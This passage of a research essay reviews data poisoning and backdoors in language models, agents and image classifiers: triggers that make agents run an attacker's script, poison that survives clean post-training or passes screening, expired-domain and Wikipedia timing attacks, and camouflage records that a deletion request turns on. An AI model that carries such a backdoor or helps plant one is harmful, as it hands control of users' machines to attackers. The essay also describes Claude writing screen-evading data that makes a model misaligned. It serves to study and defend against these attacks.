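The pattern also held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that it switched from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success rate depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, and hardly at all on whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In a fine-tuning experiment, a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result.

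The lender's example suggests a reason, since honest records without the code never change v. In a real network, honest records do change the weights involved, because all tasks share them. But larger models learn more from each example, which may offset some of the dilution. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poison to learn the backdoor. Consistent with this, their attacks needed more poisoned examples in total when they put many in the same batch.

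These experiments do not establish how long a backdoor lasts. When the team continued training on clean text alone, the success rate of the German-switching backdoor slowly declined. It declined differently in each of three versions of the attack, although all three had started near 100%.

### Survival through clean post-training

Before releasing a language model, developers usually follow pretraining, the long first stage on web text, with post-training on smaller collections of example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks with checkable results. If post-training removed backdoors, poison in web text would matter much less. *BadNets* had already given reason to doubt that it would, because the trigger still lowered a sign classifier's accuracy by 25% on average after Gu and colleagues retrained the classifier for another task.

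Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining to the finished agent. They pretrained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. All the post-training data were clean. The finished agents carried out requests by issuing commands to a computer, and the backdoor made them issue one that downloads and runs a script from an attacker's address.

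The team tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company might type without the attacker doing anything.

The abstract gives an attack success rate of roughly 92% for the largest model. This figure is for the file-path trigger only, and a prompt counts as a success if the malicious command appears in any of 32 samples. The command appeared in 50.9% of individual samples. The table shows both measures after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

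| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with a success in any of 32 samples | Successful individual samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare characters | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare characters | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare characters | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend the 32-sample measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is a fair way to estimate an attacker's chances over many uses, but the last column gives the risk in a single request.

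The risk was also uneven. If every prompt had carried the same 1.8% risk per sample, about 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 samples. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must cluster in certain prompts and training runs. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the individual-sample rate ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% across runs.

Even so, the control tests leave little doubt that the poison caused the behaviour. Models pretrained without poison never issued the command, with or without a trigger. The poisoned models issued it in none of the samples on a standard set of command-line requests, and in at most 0.06% of samples on the rare-character test prompts with the trigger removed. The poisoned models also kept their general ability. After pretraining, the largest ones averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

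Post-training on clean data made the backdoor more active. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the 32-sample rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, then stayed about the same. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversational format that agents use. Testing for backdoors straight after pretraining could therefore greatly underestimate the danger.

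Documents that stated the hidden rule as a fact, in ordinary prose, had far more effect than imitation conversations that showed an agent following it. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the 32-sample rates were 92.7% for documents and 3.2% for conversations. The team tentatively suggests that clean conversations overwrite a learned pattern of reply more easily than a learned belief. A filter for suspicious transcripts would miss the documents, which are the more effective form.

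### Clean data that strengthens poison

Clarke and colleagues found that additional honest data can make a backdoor much stronger, although one would expect it to weaken the backdoor or leave it unchanged. They fine-tuned a handwritten-digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. When the team put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised the rate to 60.5%. On images without the patch, the rate was at most 0.3%.

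In the original data, every digit from 0 to 4 had both the patch and the label 7, so the classifier could predict the label from either the patch or the shape of the digit. The added images ruled out the shape. In the lender's case, if the snapshot held only the four planted records, any p and v that add up to zero would fit them equally well. The honest loans fix p at 30%, so v must account for the difference. The clean records must be of the same kind as the poisoned ones to have this effect. When 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 were added instead, the rate fell to 6.2%.

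The effect also appeared in a variant of the subliminal-learning experiments. A teacher model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. A student trained on those lists alone never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on both sets answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

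Clarke and colleagues propose a simple regression model as an explanation. It predicts L, the fraction of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

The training data contain n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean ones match the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same apart from the trigger and the trait). The constants a and c are penalties for moving away from the original model. The first applies to the task, and the second, which is much larger, applies to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, which the team chose for illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

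The formula reproduces the general shape of the results but doesn't account for all of them. For example, it doesn't predict that one of the two language models learned to answer in German without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists.

A reviewer who tests a suspicious batch of records by training a model on that batch alone may find nothing, even though the same batch could create a backdoor once a developer mixes it with honest data. Attackers can also plant a backdoor along with records that keep it inactive until a deletion request removes those records.

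### Whether the number or the share matters

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the 0.1% share corresponds to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish. The two findings are compatible, because the number of documents needed can be nearly constant across model sizes and still differ between behaviours. Producing random text straight after pretraining is presumably easier to learn than issuing an exact command, in an unfamiliar format, after three stages of clean training.

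The team also lowered the share of poison for the largest model, using the rare-character trigger and a single training run at each level. The 32-sample success rate was 20.0% at a share of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably chance. Because the total amount of text stayed the same, the number of poisoned documents fell along with their share, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

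In Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, the same share of poison could produce a strong backdoor in a large training set and none in a small one, which suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. But once clean examples were so plentiful that the average batch held less than one poisoned example, adding more clean examples weakened the backdoor. The paper also cites an earlier study of the human preference data used in post-training, where poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to create a backdoor that worked on all harmful requests.

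The regression formula suggests how both can matter. With unlimited clean data of the same kind, L approaches

$$\frac{n_p}{n_p + c}$$

If the penalty c stays fixed as the dataset grows, the limit depends only on the number of poisoned records. But some training programs average the loss over all records while leaving the penalty unchanged, which has the same effect as making c grow in proportion to the dataset. The limit then depends only on the poisoned records' share of the dataset. Real training is more complicated than either case, so a reviewer who finds suspicious documents should record both their number and their percentage. In a large web collection, the percentage for 250 documents would round to zero.

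### Poison that passes screening

Developers often screen training data for harmful content. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested such a screen in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write data that would pass the screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning broadly inclined to harmful behaviour. Claude could practise against the screen and, given enough attempts, succeeded. It mostly hid the harmful behaviour in fiction and role-play.

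A real attacker would seldom have a copy of the screen to practise on, and Anthropic describes the screen as one of several defences. The experiment also concerned general misbehaviour and did not require a trigger. It is still evidence that data can look harmless to an automated reviewer and yet teach a model something harmful. Screening for the trigger can also fail, because one method can teach a model to respond to particular prompts that never appear in the training data, according to Souly and colleagues.

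Hu and colleagues assume that post-training data are usually private and safe, but attackers may be able to reach this stage too. In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 Microsoft article about attacks on coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on a user's computer. Souly and colleagues mention that attackers might also act through the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning examples. Post-training datasets are much smaller than web collections, so people can realistically read a good part of them, but a company that builds on someone else's checkpoint may not have any of the records.

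### How realistic the experiments are

Laboratory backdoors may be much simpler than a real attack would need to be. Researchers choose a fixed trigger and a fixed response, insert the poison themselves and know what to look for afterwards. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not planted commands that adapt to the machine an agent is working on, or flaws tailored to each program a coding agent edits. Their largest model is also far smaller than leading commercial ones. With the prose documents, the success rate rose with model size in every comparison, but they tested only three sizes. *BadNets* and most later studies likewise report on models that the researchers trained for the purpose, and *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments only in controlled benchmark environments.

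The objection is weaker for triggers than for the rest of the attack. After the first stage of post-training, the file-path trigger worked 92.2% of the time on paths that the poison had contained and 92.0% on new ones, so the model had evidently learned a general pattern. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the trigger is any code from the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The author trained models to repair security flaws correctly in any software project, but also to add one harmless extra line when the code came from the kernel, which they recognised from its file paths and coding style. Because the author had full control over the training, the experiment shows what a model can learn but is little evidence of how easily an outsider could teach it.

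A simple response can also do complicated harm. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the command is always the same, but it downloads a script that the attacker can change at any time without modifying the model again.

An attacker's access to the training data is the hardest part to judge. The experiment assumes that about 500,000 poisoned documents reach the training data intact and land at random positions. A real attacker would first have to publish them and get them past the developer's filters. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that edits to Wikipedia could poison about 0.27% of one common pretraining dataset, so a share of 0.1% may be possible.

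Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect, because a developer may not be able to recognise the poison or the trigger. Whatever sets off the backdoor, the agent still has to issue the command, and a separate program can block it or ask a person to approve it. These checks don't remove the backdoor from the model's weights.

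## When the source is corrected but the training copy is not

Correcting a web page does not correct the copies already collected for training. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly and publishers correct their articles, but the next model may still learn the error if its training data includes a copy made before the correction.

This argument assumes that developers copied the source after the correction, or that they refresh their copy. If a record becomes wrong at time a and someone corrects it at time b, a copy made at time t contains the error when

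$$a \le t < b$$

and it keeps the error however good the source becomes later. Refreshing can also backfire. Sources sometimes change for the worse, and then the newer copy is the wrong one.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks on training data. One changes what a web address delivers after a dataset has listed it. The other makes a false edit to Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy is made.

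### Addresses whose content changes

Many image datasets list web addresses instead of including the images, because distributing the images would raise problems of storage, privacy and copyright. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the images. The list stays fixed, but the owner of an address can change the image there at any time. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who train on it see different images.

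An attacker can gain control of some addresses by buying their expired domains. When an owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can register it. The team measured how many images in popular datasets were on expired domains, and what share of each dataset a buyer could control for $1,000.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Minimum share for sale at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
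| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones can be vulnerable too. Compiling COYO-700M took nearly a year, so some of its domains had already expired when it was released. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images.

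The attacker cannot change the captions, so the team tested whether replacing images alone could poison a model. For each of ten words, such as "apple", they took 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M whose captions contained the word and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. The model trained on this copy gave six of the ten pictures the false label, although each set of replacements made up only 0.00025% of the dataset.

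Developers who downloaded the images before a domain changed hands would be unaffected. To find out how many people still download these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests without supplying any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack on Conceptual Captions 3M or LAION-400M. They did find a domain whose new owner answered every image request with an advertisement, which would pair each of the domain's old captions with an advertisement. Harmless changes are far more common. About nine months after the release of LAION-400M, 183 million of its 408 million images had changed, by a sensitive measure of similarity. Two teams that download the same dataset at different times may therefore train on quite different images.

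### Edits that editors undo

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live pages and instead publishes complete copies at intervals, which many developers use for training. Editors can revert a false edit by restoring the earlier text, but this does not change a published copy that already contains the false edit.

Carlini and colleagues found that about half of all reverts on English Wikipedia came within five minutes, but slow ones raised the average to 2.5 hours. A false edit that lasts 2.5 hours has a 0.35% chance of appearing in a copy made at a random moment in a 30-day month. An honest mistake may go unnoticed for much longer. If it lasts a week, the chance is 23%, and if it lasts more than a month, a monthly copy is certain to include it.

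A vandal can improve on 0.35% by timing the edit, an attack the researchers call frontrunning. Wikipedia copied its articles in a fixed order, on published dates and at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict to within about an hour when it would copy a given article. They estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would get into the copy, allowing for edits made too late to be copied or early enough for editors to revert them. Across 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, partly because smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and their timing is easier to predict.

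The researchers calculated these figures from past edits and made none themselves. The calculation leaves out account blocks and limits on editing speed, which would stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia. It also assumes a single attempt per article, but a vandal targeting only a few articles could try again.

Carlini and colleagues propose that Wikipedia either copy its articles in random order over 24 hours or hold each copy for a day and apply any reverts before releasing it. With random ordering, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would miss the copy about 90% of the time. Editors catch about 90% of the vandalism they eventually revert within a day, compared with 50% in five minutes, so holding the copy would cut the amount left in it to a fifth. Only trusted moderators could change the held copy, since an attacker could otherwise use the extra day to delete true statements.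 Honest corrections from everyone else would have to wait for the next copy.

Since the study, Wikimedia has switched to publishing copies of Wikipedia monthly. A reply on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker of the foundation behind Wikipedia, confirms that they used to come out on the 1st and 20th of each month. The monthly schedule gives attackers fewer opportunities, but the time of copying is no harder to predict, and a false edit that gets in stays in the latest copy for longer.

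Developers can also remove reverted edits themselves if they have an article's full history. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset built from the April 2026 copy of French Wikipedia, finds them by looking for a version identical to one of the 15 before it. An editor rejected the versions in between, so the dataset leaves them out of its record of added and deleted text. This method misses corrections that reword a false sentence instead of restoring the old text. The full history keeps the text of every reverted version, so a model trained on it without such a step would be trained on those versions too.

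None of these measures affects edits that editors accept. *Small edits, large models* (2026) documents how Wikipedia edits by a group of animal-welfare advocates influenced language models. The edits were factual, complied with Wikipedia's policies and survived review. A day's delay would also not stop a misleading edit that reviewers failed to recognise.

### Checksums that reject corrections

Correcting the source works better when a dataset is a list of web addresses than when it is a finished copy, because each new download collects whatever the source now contains. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes someone who found their medical records through LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion images. When they asked for removal, one of the people behind LAION replied that the hosting website was responsible, since LAION stored no images. The reply was unhelpful but partly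 right. If the website deletes the file, later downloads of LAION-5B cannot include it, and neither can later downloads of CommonPool, another dataset that lists many of the same images. Deleting the file does not remove it from copies people have already downloaded.

When a dataset lists an image by its web address, an attacker can replace the image at that address just as someone making an honest correction can. Carlini and colleagues recommend detecting such changes with a type of checksum called a cryptographic hash, which is a short string computed from a file. Even a tiny change to the file gives a different string, and it is practically impossible to construct another file with the same string. The maintainer publishes the checksum of each original image, and the downloading program discards any image that does not match.

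Six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, adopted the proposal to publish checksums. The researchers also added an option to verify checksums to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. But publishing checksums does little if nobody verifies them, and most of the popular download programs for PubFig and FaceScrub ignored the ones those datasets already had. Three large datasets released after the study first appeared had no checksums.

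One reason to leave the check optional is that it discards so many images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original checksum. The check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably because websites had resized or recompressed them. A looser checksum that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but attackers can craft malicious images that pass it.

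A checksum rejects corrections along with other changes. Suppose a museum's website shows the wrong painting above a correct caption, and a dataset lists the image's address, the caption and the checksum of the wrong image. The museum then puts up the right painting. The next download would include the correction if the program didn't check the checksum, but a program that does will discard the new image, and the record will be lost. If 1,000 museums had made this mistake and 400 had fixed it, a download with the check would contain the 600 uncorrected errors and none of the 400 corrections.

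If the painting was right and the caption was wrong, the checksum doesn't catch the error. The museum corrects the caption on its page, but the dataset has its own copy of the old caption, and the image still passes the check because it hasn't changed.

### What signed corrections would add

A checksum can show whether a file has changed, but not whether the change is an improvement. For each approved change, the maintainer could therefore publish an entry with the address, the old checksum, the new checksum or a notice of withdrawal, any new caption, a version number and a reason. The maintainer would sign the entry with a private key, and anyone could verify the signature with the matching public key. The downloading program would then accept the museum's new painting but reject an image from someone who had bought an expired domain. People with stored copies could use the old checksum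 to find the wrong image and replace it.

The signing key has to belong to the dataset's maintainer, or to a publisher whose key the maintainer recorded when first listing the address. Control of the domain is not enough, because Carlini and colleagues obtained valid security certificates for the domains they bought, and an attacker could do the same and sign as the new owner.

A version number lets the program detect an outdated list. The team also suggests a public log, like those for website certificates, which would reveal a maintainer who gave different lists to different users. But a signature only proves who approved a change, so someone still has to decide whether the change is right. For Conceptual Captions 3M, that would have meant reviewing up to 1.8 million images.

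### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Creators sometimes withdraw an entire dataset. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) traced two that disappeared from their official sites in April 2019 after criticism of how their creators had collected the images. MS-Celeb-1M contained photographs of celebrities' faces, and DukeMTMC contained video of people on Duke University's campus. The objections were ethical, not about false records, but copies of the datasets would have spread in the same way if the labels had been wrong.

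| What remained after withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Available on two public sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Online collections of trained models | 20 | None found |
| Uses in 2020 papers, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

Scaling up the last row from the sample gives an estimate of about 270 and 365 uses in one year, most of them through derived datasets. Five of the datasets derived from MS-Celeb-1M were attempts to remove its many errors, so corrected versions circulated alongside the original.

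The creators of some withdrawn datasets did not clearly tell people to stop using them. Microsoft told a journalist that it had taken down its MS-Celeb-1M dataset "because the research challenge is over". According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), the creators of three of six prominent withdrawn datasets gave no reason. The paper proposes posting a standard withdrawal report at the dataset's permanent identifier, so that the explanation stays online after the data are gone.

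Even a clear notice might not reach the people who use the models. MS-Celeb-1M was licensed only for non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found that just three of 21 online collections of models trained on it repeated this condition. Correction notices will probably get lost in the same way.

There is some evidence that the use of withdrawn datasets declines over time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub still used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. The search used Google to look for the dataset's name and covered only public code, so it would have missed companies' internal systems and models whose documentation does not name their training data.

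### The cleaned release of LAION-5B

LAION handled a withdrawal more thoroughly. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to confirmed or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset down the same day and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove suspect links. In August 2024, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed (LAION, 2024). Many of these links were probably already dead.

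The checksums that LAION had computed in response to the Carlini study, to block changes, also helped it find the records to remove. Child-protection organisations keep lists of checksums of known illegal images, and LAION compared more than 16 million of these with its own without opening any suspect images.

LAION also gave people with older copies a way to apply the correction: they can compare their copy with the new list and delete every record missing from it. Publishing the 2,236 links would have created a directory of illegal images. The main new version instead omits about 65 million records, most of them lawful, so nobody can tell from the comparison which ones were illegal. As a result, people delete roughly 29,000 other records for each suspect one. This removes only about 1% of a dataset with billions of records, but a hospital with 500 cases of a rare disease could not lose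 that many records for each suspect one.

This correction only reaches people who choose to apply it, and it does not change models that have already been trained. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that the company Runway had recently removed one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Runway could not remove copies that users had already downloaded. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) says that LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of images from LAION's lists, is still widely used to train image generators.

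Training on data from a withdrawn dataset is weak evidence that a model learned from the dataset's bad records. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) raises the case of PLIP, a medical image model whose developers used 32,000 images from LAION-5B. A random sample of that size would have about a 1% chance of including any of the 2,236 links. The developers could check whether theirs did if they had kept a list of the images they used.

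### Archives that cannot be edited

Common Crawl, the non-profit web archive from which language models probably learned "vegetative electron microscopy", regularly publishes new crawls and keeps the old ones. The latest contains 2.2 billion pages collected between 6 and 19 November, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), writes that the organization cannot edit the published files "without breaking their integrity". If a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and blocks access to the old copies through its public search tools. As with checksums, keeping the archive fixed protects researchers against unnoticed changes but also preserves what a publisher has corrected or deleted.

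The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and that November a spokesperson for the newspaper said Common Crawl had complied. PPC Land's *common crawl supplies paywalled content to ai companies despite publisher objections* reports that a later investigation by *The Atlantic* found many of the articles still in the archives. The spokesperson then said the newspaper understood that most of them had been removed and that work on the rest was in progress, which is hard to reconcile with files that nobody can edit. Skrenta warns that an empty search result does not show what the archive stores, so a publisher cannot confirm a removal by searching the index. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that a trade body for US publishers demanded the removal of its members' existing content in June 2026.

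Many users of the archive did not know that publishers had asked to opt out, so Common Crawl (2025) published a list of these requests. This is a workable compromise because the files stay intact and developers can use the list to filter them. However, it depends on developers checking the list, and the list covers publishers who want to opt out, not articles that contain errors.

Developers usually train on smaller collections filtered from the raw archive, such as FineWeb, and someone would have to correct these copies too. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces one such route using junk pages that a program called Nepenthes generates to trap AI crawlers. Common Crawl captured 53 of these pages in 2025, and one turned up in FineWeb with a timestamp that matched the capture to the second. The study's reproduction of FineWeb's filters let through only 3% of the Nepenthes pages, but a filtering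 process for program code let through 93.6% of deliberately defective code from another such tool. Filters of this kind select pages that look well made, and the uncorrected version of a published article usually looks well made.

Refreshing these collections is also becoming harder. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, using samples from popular websites. By August 2025, sites had blocked Common Crawl's crawler from the pages that supplied more than 20% of the sampled text it had collected before 2024. If a site corrects one of these pages while the block is in place, the crawler cannot collect the new version, and the collection keeps the old one.

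## How a deletion request can activate a hidden backdoor

Honouring a deletion request can make a model less safe. Two records can cancel each other out, and deleting one of them then restores the effect of the other. If each record acted alone, deletion would only make the model depend less on the requester's data, and removing a poisoned record would benefit everyone.

### Fifty approvals and sixty refusals

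Suppose the lender accepts training records from outside contributors, and one contributor supplies 110 records with an odd code in the comments field. Fifty describe applicants the lender should refuse but are labelled "approve", and the other 60 are labelled "refuse". No other records contain the code. When an application contains the code, the model follows the majority of the matching records and refuses it. An inspector who happened to try the code would find nothing wrong.

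The contributor then lawfully deletes the 60 refusals. Only the 50 approvals are left, and the model now approves anyone who enters the code. Deleting 11 refusals would have been enough, since that would have left 50 approvals against 49 refusals.

The 60 refusals are camouflage records, which keep a backdoor inactive while they remain in the training data. Genuine records can have the same effect by chance, as in the earlier example, where 40 ordinary applicants happened to use an attacker's code. If enough of those people asked for their records to be deleted, they could activate the backdoor without knowing it existed.

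Retraining from scratch doesn't help. The remaining records contain 50 approvals with the code and no refusals, so a new model trained on them learns the backdoor from the start. Machine unlearning aims to imitate that new model, so the better it works, the more fully it activates the backdoor. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) describes a related problem in which developers find only some of the poisoned records. When they delete those and retrain, the model learns the trigger again from the records they missed.

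Neural networks don't count votes, but records can cancel out in them too. In the simplest case there are two classes, labelled 1 and −1, and the loss for a record is −y f(x), where f(x) is the model's output and y is the label. If an attacker adds a poisoned record and a copy with the opposite label, their combined loss is

$$-y\,f(x) + y\,f(x) = 0$$

whatever the weights are. Training on both records gives the same model as training on neither, and deleting the copy leaves the poison to act alone. Most networks use other losses, for which this cancellation is only approximate. A developer could also find such pairs easily by searching for identical images with different labels.

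### Hiding a single misclassification

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) introduced camouflage records. The attack it describes has no trigger and makes a model misclassify one particular image. In the paper's example, an attacker wants a social media platform's automatic filter to pass an indecent picture of a politician, but only just before an election. Ordinary poison would take effect as soon as the platform deployed the model, whereas camouflage lets the attacker choose the date.

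The team altered training images so slightly that a person would still give them the same labels. They designed the poisoned images to push the model's weights in roughly the same direction as training on the target image with a false label would. The camouflage images pushed the weights back towards giving the target its true label. The attack counted as a success only if the model classified the target correctly before the deletion and incorrectly after it.

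The first tests used support vector machines that classified small photographs as animals or machines. Poisoned images made up 0.2% of the data and camouflage images 0.4%. About 70% of the attacks succeeded, and the models' accuracy on other images stayed at roughly 81.6%.

Results for neural networks varied more. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the camouflage worked at least 70% of the time for four types of network and about 30% of the time for two others. On two collections of larger photographs, the poison worked in only 25% to 50% of runs, and the camouflage hid it in at least half of those. The team had to alter about 13% of the training images in these collections, which changed the models' overall accuracy by up to 7%.

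Di and colleagues argue that even a low success rate is a credible threat, because an attacker can test several attempts on their own copy of the model and submit one that works. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten works is 89%. The argument assumes that an attack that works on the copy will also work on the real model.

The attacker has to know a lot to make such a copy. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the model's design and could compute gradients on a trained version, for example by having the training data. The attack also worked to some extent when the developer used a different design. The developer in these experiments handled the deletion by retraining from scratch. In a further test, an approximate unlearning method also activated the attack.

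### Hiding a trigger

*ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) presents an attack that hides a trigger-activated backdoor without access to the model. In its scenario, a company trains on its users' data and lets them withdraw it later. The attacker submits images that contain the trigger and a false label and, for each one, five camouflage images with the same trigger, a little random noise and the correct label. The model therefore gets conflicting evidence about whether the trigger predicts the false label.

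The team tested four kinds of trigger on four image datasets and deleted the camouflage with SISA, the exact unlearning method that retrains only the affected shards. The table shows the average attack success rates.

| Image collection | Poison without camouflage | Poison with camouflage | After deleting the camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.06% | 17.89% | 99.31% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 97.56% | 6.62% | 96.48% |
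| CIFAR-100 | 95.65% | 9.24% | 93.75% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.96% | 11.57% | 95.23% |

Deletion restored the backdoor to almost full strength. Before the deletion, three well-known backdoor detectors missed it. All three look for signs that a trigger controls the model's answers, and the trigger seldom did so in these models. With only one camouflage image per poisoned image, the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 was still between 52% and 63%, and the detectors could find the simplest trigger.

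This camouflage takes a lot of data. For the simplest trigger, the poisoned images amounted to 1% of the clean data, or 500 images on CIFAR-10, along with 2,500 camouflage images. By the same calculation, the trigger that needed the most poison would take 5,000 poisoned images and 25,000 camouflage images. A request to delete 25,000 images would attract attention, and a reviewer could also notice the false labels on the poisoned images.

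*BadFU* (2025) extends the idea to federated learning, where participants send only model updates. A malicious participant trains on both poisoned and camouflage records, and later asks to have the camouflage records unlearned. The participant can make the camouflage records without knowing anything about the shared model.

### Correct labels and a lawful request

Some deletion attacks rely on requests that a careful company would reject. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) points out that many attacks assume someone can ask a model to unlearn data it was never trained on, such as a tiger image when the model was trained on cats and dogs. On a social network, however, attackers can delete only the accounts they control.

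*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) presents an attack designed for these stricter conditions. Every record keeps its correct label, and the attacker deletes only records that it supplied and that the developer used in training. The poisoned images all belong to the class the attacker wants the model to choose, and each contains a different faint trigger. The camouflage images come from other classes. Poisoned images made up 1% of the data and camouflage images 3%, and on CIFAR-10 the attacker deleted 250 camouflage images.

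| Unlearning method | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy on clean images, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISA (exact) | 8.91% | 89.01% | 91.39%, 90.82% |
| First-Order (approximate) | 12.67% | 87.87% | 93.35%, 83.24% |
| PUMA (approximate) | 13.74% | 86.99% | 93.38%, 80.77% |

With the two approximate methods, the model also lost at least ten percentage points of accuracy on clean images, which a routine test would reveal. Much of this loss came from the unlearning method itself. When Zhao and colleagues used First-Order to make an unpoisoned model unlearn 250 random images, its accuracy fell by more than seven points.

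The team also checked whether any deletion would have activated the backdoor. They applied the First-Order method to the same poisoned model but gave it the unaltered versions of the 250 camouflage images. The attack success rate rose from 12.67% to 36.78%, compared with 87.87% when they removed the camouflage images themselves. So removing the camouflage explains about two thirds of the increase, and the rest would have happened anyway.

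The SISA result is harder to explain. If the percentages refer to all 50,000 training images, there were about 500 poisoned images and 1,500 camouflage images. After the deletion, 1,250 camouflage images remained, or 2.5 for each poisoned image. Yet models trained with only two camouflage images per poisoned image had an attack success rate of 21.84%. Those models may have used triggers tuned for a different unlearning method, and the 250 deleted images may have been unusually influential. Still, other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the 89% figure.

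The attacker in this study never sees the real model, but does have to train stand-in models on similar data and simulate both training and unlearning. The attack still worked when the stand-in and the real model had different designs, and it usually worked when they used different unlearning methods.

### Other hostile uses of deletion

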